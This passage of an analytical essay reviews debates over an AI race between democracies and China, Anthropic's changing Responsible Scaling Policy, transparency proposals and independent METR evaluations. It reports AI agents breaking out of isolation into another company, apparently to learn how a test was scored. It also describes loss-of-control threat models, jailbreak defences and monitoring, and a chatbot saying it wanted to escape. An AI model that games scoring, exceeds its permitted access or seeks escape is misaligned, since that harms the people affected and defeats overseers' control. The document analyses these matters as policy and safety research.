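Amodei is also hopeful about politics within countries. If democracies control the best AI, they can counter propaganda and help people in autocracies get accurate information, and he thinks accurate information favours democracy. Mowshowitz was "highly suspicious" of this. T. Greer pointed out that liberals cannot win free and fair elections in countries containing most of the world's population. Truthful information might then help voters choose governments that the coalition dislikes. Amodei could accept such results as democratic, but they would not spread liberal values as he hopes.

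Haydn Belfield, who studies the politics of AI, asked how the targets of the plan would react. Instead of giving up, rivals could seek an agreement or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. Belfield caricatured the plan as telling China's leaders about a long-term scheme for "containment, regime change and hegemony" and asking them not to disrupt it. The danger would be greatest before the coalition had secured its lead, when a rival could still stop it. Offering to share AI's benefits might reduce that danger, but only if rivals trusted the coalition to keep sharing once it no longer needed their cooperation.

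### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) made a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the race for AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. If the West races, he argued, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expected somebody to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and everyone, including whoever built it, would then lose power to the machines.

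Tegmark's argument depends on powerful AI being harder to control than to build. He says most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also says the first AGI will probably combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and that research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company with a secret plan would have strong reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would much rather its competitors' AI were under control.

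One reader responded with a plan to train AI on many examples of human values before it becomes capable enough to deceive its trainers. Tegmark replied that the plan lacked the kind of risk estimate that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. He has a point about the standard of proof, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure nearly certain, and his argument that this is a suicide race depends on failure being at least likely.

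As an alternative, Tegmark proposes tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. Countries would approve it under national safety standards, as they do drugs and aircraft, and would hold AGI back until its makers could show with numbers that it was safe. Each country would adopt the standards to protect itself, and the United States and China would then have reason to align their rules and press other countries to follow. Tegmark thinks that tool AI could deliver most of what people want from AI, including cures and cheap energy, and that AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

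Readers objected that this definition counts only safe systems as tool AI, and that a very capable assistant could help somebody build the dangerous kind. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban unrestricted assistants as well. The argument from self-interest is also weaker for AI than for drugs, because a bad drug mostly harms people in the country that approves it, while an AI that escapes control could harm everyone. A country that regulates its own AI strictly would still be exposed to AI built elsewhere.

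### When racing beats holding back

A few invented numbers show where Amodei and Tegmark disagree. Say that a win for the democracies, with AI under control, is worth 1, and a rival's controlled win is worth 0.2. Loss of control is worth 0, whoever was ahead. A deal in which both sides hold back is worth 0.5, because it is safe but delays the benefits. The democracies have a 60% chance of winning a race, and *p* is the chance that control holds. Racing is then worth:

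*p* × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.68*p*

Racing beats the deal only if *p* is above about 0.74. Critch put the chance of failure at 25%, which makes *p* 0.75 and racing barely better, at 0.51 to 0.50. But he was not estimating the odds in an all-out race, where both sides would have less time for safety.

If the democracies stop and the rival carries on, the rival wins and the outcome is worth 0.2*p*, less than the 0.68*p* from racing at the same *p*. Stopping alone is better only if it makes control more than 3.4 times as likely to hold, which is possible only if *p* starts below about 0.29. Tegmark's plan therefore depends on both sides holding back. A modest slowdown is easier to justify. If it cut the chance of winning from 60% to 50% but raised *p* from 0.60 to 0.70, the expected value would rise slightly, from 0.41 to 0.42.

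One reader of Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. Another replied that both sides may expect authoritarian rule if AI stays under control, and disagree only about whether it will. Tegmark answered that without a convincing plan for control, building AGI would be crazy even for someone who feared authoritarian rule more.

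The model partly supports Tegmark. If a rival's win is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the chance of control needed to justify racing rises from 0.74 to 0.83, because the rival might win the race. Fear of authoritarian rule is a better argument for racing when no deal is available, when the rival would cheat, or when a deal would leave dictators secure. If that last reason reduces the value of holding back to 0.3, the required chance of control is only 0.44.

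Much therefore depends on whether each side could check that the other was keeping a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one possibility in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would ban rapid self-improvement, publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models, and let several countries reach similar levels of AI capability. Under this plan, superintelligence would arrive around 2040. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy the other's new computing power. The plan addresses cheating directly, but it would require two rivals to let each other destroy some of their most valuable equipment.

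### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

In January, Amodei still wanted an entente. He argued in his essay on risks that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He rejected the idea that AI will go wrong by default, but thought competition between companies would make it increasingly hard to work on keeping AI under control, and that only legislation could solve this. Glenn Lockwood, who annotated the essay, agreed that caution at some companies would not be enough if others ignored the problem. The magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and pointed to the conduct of the American government that would wield the technology. That criticism exposes a weakness in the entente strategy,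 which gives the coalition great power and relies on its members to stay democratic.

By June Amodei worried that governments could not keep up. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. That month Anthropic said that AI companies, including itself, should be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that a slowdown would be hard to monitor or enforce.

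The larger change came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI so that work on safety can catch up. In 2024 he had wanted the democracies to scale quickly. One of his reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

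Others attacked the proposal from opposite directions. One objection appears in the headline of an article by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance. He also saw a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while treating a Chinese lead as a grave danger. He asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide everything.

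Amodei can hold both views if he wants a slowdown small enough to keep the democracies ahead. This is consistent with the model, provided the extra time makes control more likely.

The writer Erik Davis returned to the 2024 essay on 21 September and could no longer imagine the benefits it described outweighing the harms now emerging. He wrote that a tenfold improvement in cancer research would come with similar improvements in scams, surveillance and weapons.

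Amodei has also become warier of trusting any one government. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a September interview in which he said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, but said this would take years. Lovely objected that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

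### The evidence on control and on China

Events since 2024 give some support to those who doubted the assumption that AI would stay under control. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That is far from a bid for power, but it shows that a company can lose control of its agents even when their aims are narrow. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These are only opinions, but the staff have seen models that the public has not.

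The evidence on how far China trails the United States in AI is mixed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap may be wider, since his comparison leaves out models that American companies have not released.

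If the lead really is about three months, a rival would soon catch up if the democracies slowed down on their own. China's shortage of computing power may matter more once powerful AI exists, because running millions of copies takes enormous numbers of chips. Even if China then matched the best American model, it might not be able to run nearly as many copies.

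## The week's other news on safety rules, transparency and testing

Four days after Amodei published his essay, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules for what safeguards it must have, depending on the dangerous abilities its models show. The policy set out what Anthropic would do to maintain the control over AI that the essay took for granted.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

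Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities and to apply stricter safeguards if the model reached a set threshold. In the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company commits not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Each numbered set of safeguards is an AI Safety Level (ASL). In October 2024 Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. A model would require ASL-3 if it could either help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out AI research autonomously.

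Anthropic added the threshold for AI research because AI that speeds up AI development could advance faster than the company could evaluate it. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which used to trigger stricter safeguards automatically, now led only to more tests and faster preparation.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records other changes that gave the company more room for judgement. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. It replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with statements of what the safeguards must achieve. It also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations, up from three.

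Under the ASL-3 deployment standard, a model open to the public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of it. For internal use and trusted customers, access controls and monitoring could be enough. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four planned layers of protection. First, it would adjust access to suit the user. Second, classifiers (AI models trained to spot dangerous content) would screen requests and answers in real time. Third, slower checks would follow, perhaps with a small model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around the safeguards).

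The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access, allow only approved software on staff computers, plant fake weights to expose intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were not binding, because the policy set the standard but not the methods for meeting it.

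### Credit and criticism in October 2024

Mowshowitz called the revision "a clear step forward" and was appalled by the angry replies to Anthropic's announcement. Dave Kasten, one of the readers he quoted, noticed what sounded like mild frustration with procedure in some footnotes and took it as a sign that people at Anthropic were actually using the policy.

Anthropic had also published its own lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests had not used basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, then lengthened the interval between evaluations and dropped the fixed margin. Mowshowitz thought the new rules were sensible in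 practice, but he was bothered that Anthropic seemed to have improvised when a rule proved hard to follow, acting in what it took to be the spirit of the rule. He warned against making a habit of this.

The detail that worried Mowshowitz most was the "extremely high" threshold for autonomous research. He expected models to reach the weapons threshold first. Kasten wanted better protection against human spies, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the security plans did not cover the physical safety of key staff away from the office.

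Michael Cohen, another critic in the newsletter, asked what Anthropic would do at ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. He suspected the company could not come up with satisfactory measures without fundamentally reworking its approach, and said each year without a plan would make this more likely.

### How the policy changed by December 2026

Cohen's suspicion has held up best. In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and stopped listing required safeguards for future levels.

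Anthropic (2026) came close to conceding Cohen's point when it explained the rewrite. It said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet would have defeated their purpose, but that one company might be unable to carry out stricter measures alone. It cited a judgement by RAND, a research organisation, that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Test results had also been harder to interpret than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high.

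Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because it reasons that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, publicly grades its progress on them, and releases Risk Reports on its models every three to six months.

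Events partly confirmed Mowshowitz's worry about changing difficult rules. In May 2025, when Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses depend little on theft by the few employees capable of it. Even so, the change went against Kasten's request for more protection against spies.

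The 2026 rewrite was a much larger retreat, though Anthropic announced it openly and before reaching the levels it had found unworkable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Because Anthropic could rewrite its commitments once they became hard to keep, they gave outsiders less protection than the 2024 wording suggested.

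The policy did, however, lead Anthropic to build better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The public goals have had some effect too. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It recorded the goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

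### The threshold for automated research

Mowshowitz was right that the weapons threshold would matter first, since the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for AI research has been much harder to define. Anthropic split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in 2026, and then revised the replacement twice.

By version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, a company's AI could meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in AI could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and look likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81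 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18. The threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the statement to an amended prospectus and found no separate company announcement. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was not certain of this. It had also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

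That admission strengthens Mowshowitz's case, because a threshold gives little warning if the company can recognise it only in hindsight. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible. Allowing a decision based on forecasts helps, but outsiders then need to see the forecasts.

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, fuller tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems. If it clearly leads every competitor, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety case. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay until its own measures match theirs. It can also pause in other circumstances.

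On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it does less to reduce the danger behind the research threshold, because a company can speed up its own research with models it never releases.

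### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

Much of this information is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it or had to tell investors. In a *Time* article that Mowshowitz discussed in the same issue, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that the public needed more information. They had disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans. Ball had spent much of the previous year fighting the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed weeks earlier. Both men thought that if people did not know what companies were building, they might pass harmful laws or fail to act when they should.

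They proposed four measures. Companies would disclose important new capabilities when they first encountered them, even in models still under development. They would also publish the goals they train their models to follow, as well as their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model is safe enough, along with the potential risks. Whistleblowers would have legal protection.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded that most of the AI safety movement wanted to centralise AI in a few opaque and unaccountable companies. Mowshowitz answered that the proposal was for the biggest companies to be more open, that its commitments could be voluntary, and that one of its authors had opposed SB 1047. Andreessen would have a better case against rules that only large companies could afford to follow, but that is a reason to exempt small developers and does not justify secrecy at large ones.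 Mowshowitz thought transparency was only a start, and that governments would also need some way to check what companies told them and to intervene if the answers were unacceptable.

Legislators have since taken up part of the programme. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This comes closest to the measure on safety cases but requires less, because companies must describe how they will judge risk rather than argue that a particular model is safe. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. On new capabilities, it requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though the public may not see these summaries.

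Anthropic's own rules match the proposal more closely. It publishes Risk Reports and a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic says its contracts will not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But its board can change all these rules, and they apply only to Anthropic.

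By November 2026 Amodei wanted legislation to go well beyond transparency. Besides risk assessments, he proposed testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. His last principle was pacing the most advanced AI. These measures would give governments the power to intervene, which Mowshowitz had found missing from the 2024 proposal.

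### Money and access for independent testers

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that brings together large donors, raised about $38 million for Project Canary, a joint effort by METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million went to METR and $21 million to RAND. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda was pleased that mainstream foundations were now paying for such work, and Mowshowitz thought safety organisations were outgrowing the small circle of donors who had supported them.

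Two years later, METR had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders would therefore examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its findings.

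METR had already begun a separate 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) described how METR examined performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

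In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold. According to Zinner, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

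Readers cannot fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if one wants AI to slow down. The arrangement still improves on self-reporting, because METR saw the evidence and could publish its disagreement, but the public has to trust METR's assessment of that evidence.

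### MLE-bench

OpenAI released its own test that month, MLE-bench, which measures how well AI can do machine learning engineering, the practical work of building and training models. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An AI agent gets the data and the task, builds and trains a model, and submits its predictions. OpenAI then compares the agent's score with the original competitors' scores. In the largest contests, a score in the top 10% earns at least a bronze medal.

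The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. Mowshowitz cited forecasts that gave a 42% chance of an AI reaching 80% by the end of 2025 and a 70% chance by the end of 2026. These imply about a 48% chance of an AI reaching 80% in 2026 if none had by the end of 2025.

Even a score of 80% would be weak evidence that AI could run a research programme, because Kaggle contestants start with a defined problem, prepared data and a clear scoring method. METR's finding of a doubled pace has a similar weakness, since much of its evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

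### Truth Terminal

The week's news also included Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had set up a website where copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other unsupervised. He then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on his own conversations with Opus, including a mock-scholarly paper about a religion based on an obscene internet meme. The resulting bot promoted the meme and said that it wanted to escape and make money. Andreessen found this funny and gave it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. Cryptocurrency traders then created a coin called GOAT based on the meme, and others sent the bot more coins in the hope that it would mention them, earning it over $300,000. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies strange behaviour in language models, saw the episode as evidence that such systems can develop aims their makers never intended. Mowshowitz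 thought that nobody involved except Ayrey had shown much intelligence, and that traders were paying for attention as usual. He also thought the bot had to behave badly to be funny. He considered it mostly harmless so long as it affected only people who had chosen to take part, but thought it might be a sign of things to come.
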